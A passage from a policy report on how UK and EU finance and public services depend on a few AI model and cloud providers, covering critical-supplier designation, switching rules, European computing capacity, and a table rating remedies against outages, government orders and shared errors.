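Britain's critical third parties regime works similarly. A cloud outage in October 2025 hit many financial firms and showed how much they depended on a few suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle from July 13, 2026, and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17. Designated companies must run resilience tests and assess themselves regularly, Tech Monitor reports.

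So neither regime has designated a company whose main business is selling models. Google is a partial exception because it makes Gemini and sells it through its cloud, and Amazon and Microsoft host other companies' models. But Britain's oversight covers only systemic services, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and it concerns whether those services keep working. It would cover a cloud failure that stopped many banks' agents, but probably not a case where the agents kept running and all misjudged the same customers.

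The case for designating model providers is getting stronger. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the most important AI systems in the Bank and FCA survey, up from 35 percent in 2024. Forty percent of respondents have high or severe concern about critical outside suppliers, and that share is expected to reach 63 percent within one to three years. But the survey covers all kinds of AI, and companies rated only about 7 percent of their systems as highly important. An outage at Anthropic might inconvenience many bank employees without threatening the financial system. The Treasury also wants to keep the number of designated companies small.

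According to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a public-private group that the Bank and the FCA set up is working on concentration risks from model providers. In July, the FCA's Sheldon Mills said Britain should review whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need their own regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*.

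Designation would not directly help the hotel or the clinic, though both might benefit if it led a provider to make its whole service more reliable. Financial companies also stay responsible for managing their own suppliers, so a bank would still need a backup.

### Rules that make switching easier

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to move to another provider and take their data with them. Starting January 12, 2027, it is due to ban switching charges. It probably covers many hosted model services, but it was written with cloud storage and software in mind. An agent's saved conversations and prompts are easy to export, but the prompts may not work on another model.

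Industry standards also make it easier to switch models. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, is a shared way to connect models to tools. A builder with 40 tools can connect them once and use them with several models, but still has to check that each new model picks the right tool.

Such rules cost providers relatively little and make backups cheaper for everyone, but they don't stop a provider from refusing to supply a competitor. Kapoor and colleagues propose requiring platforms to admit authorised agents. This would go further, but it concerns access to websites and apps more than access to models.

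### Public and European computing

Governments can also pay for computing that American companies don't own. A keynote discussion at Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Symposium 2026* (2026) treated "sovereign AI", or AI under a country's own control, as a central question of resilience. In November, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*.

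That is about $33 billion at late-November exchange rates. Epoch AI estimates that a single one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so all seven gigafactories together would cost less than one such site. The European plan is enough to run open-weight models for many hospitals and public offices, and to train respectable models, but much too small to match the American providers.

A fallback model doesn't have to match the frontier models to protect against a foreign government's order. A hospital needs one that is good enough to keep appointments going, running on machines that the US government can't switch off. Who operates the machines matters as well as where they are, because an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt still has an American owner. The chips will probably be American designs too. A new export ban could stop Europe from buying more, but installed chips would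 keep working.

The trade association techUK, whose members include large American technology companies, argues in its November paper, *AI and the Sovereignty Dividend*, that British finance doesn't "need to own the tech stack to be sovereign". It recommends more competition and choice among suppliers. This is a cheaper answer to outages and price rises than ownership, and probably a better one, but it doesn't help with a government order if every supplier is subject to the same government.

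### Which remedy covers which failure?

The ratings below are judgements, and they apply to a company that has tested whatever it plans to rely on. "Supplier conduct" covers price rises, cut-offs and forced version changes.

| Remedy | Outage | Government order | Supplier conduct | Shared error | Lack of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping shared suppliers | Shows which backups are independent | Shows which governments matter | Little | Little | Informs the company, not the public |
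| Tested backup model | Strong | Strong only if the order doesn't cover it | Strong | Weak | None |
| Routing among providers | Strong, unless the router fails | Same as a backup | Strong | Limits how much work one flaw affects | None |
| Open weights run in-house | Strong, if the machines are reliable | Strong, unless the order bans use | Strong | Weak | Opens the weights, but often not the training data |
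| Builder's own model | Same as open weights | Same as open weights | Strong | Some, if the training data differ | Only if the builder publishes |
| Better contract terms | Some compensation | None | Moderate | None | Some, if they require test results |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | Moderate | None | Little | Little | Informs regulators only |
| Interoperability rules | Make backups cheaper | Make backups cheaper | Moderate | None | None |
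| Public or European computing | Moderate | Strong for models already running there | Moderate | Little | Some, if researchers can use it |
| Ability to work without AI | Strong, but slow | Strong, but slow | Strong, but slow | Strong, if people notice the error | None |
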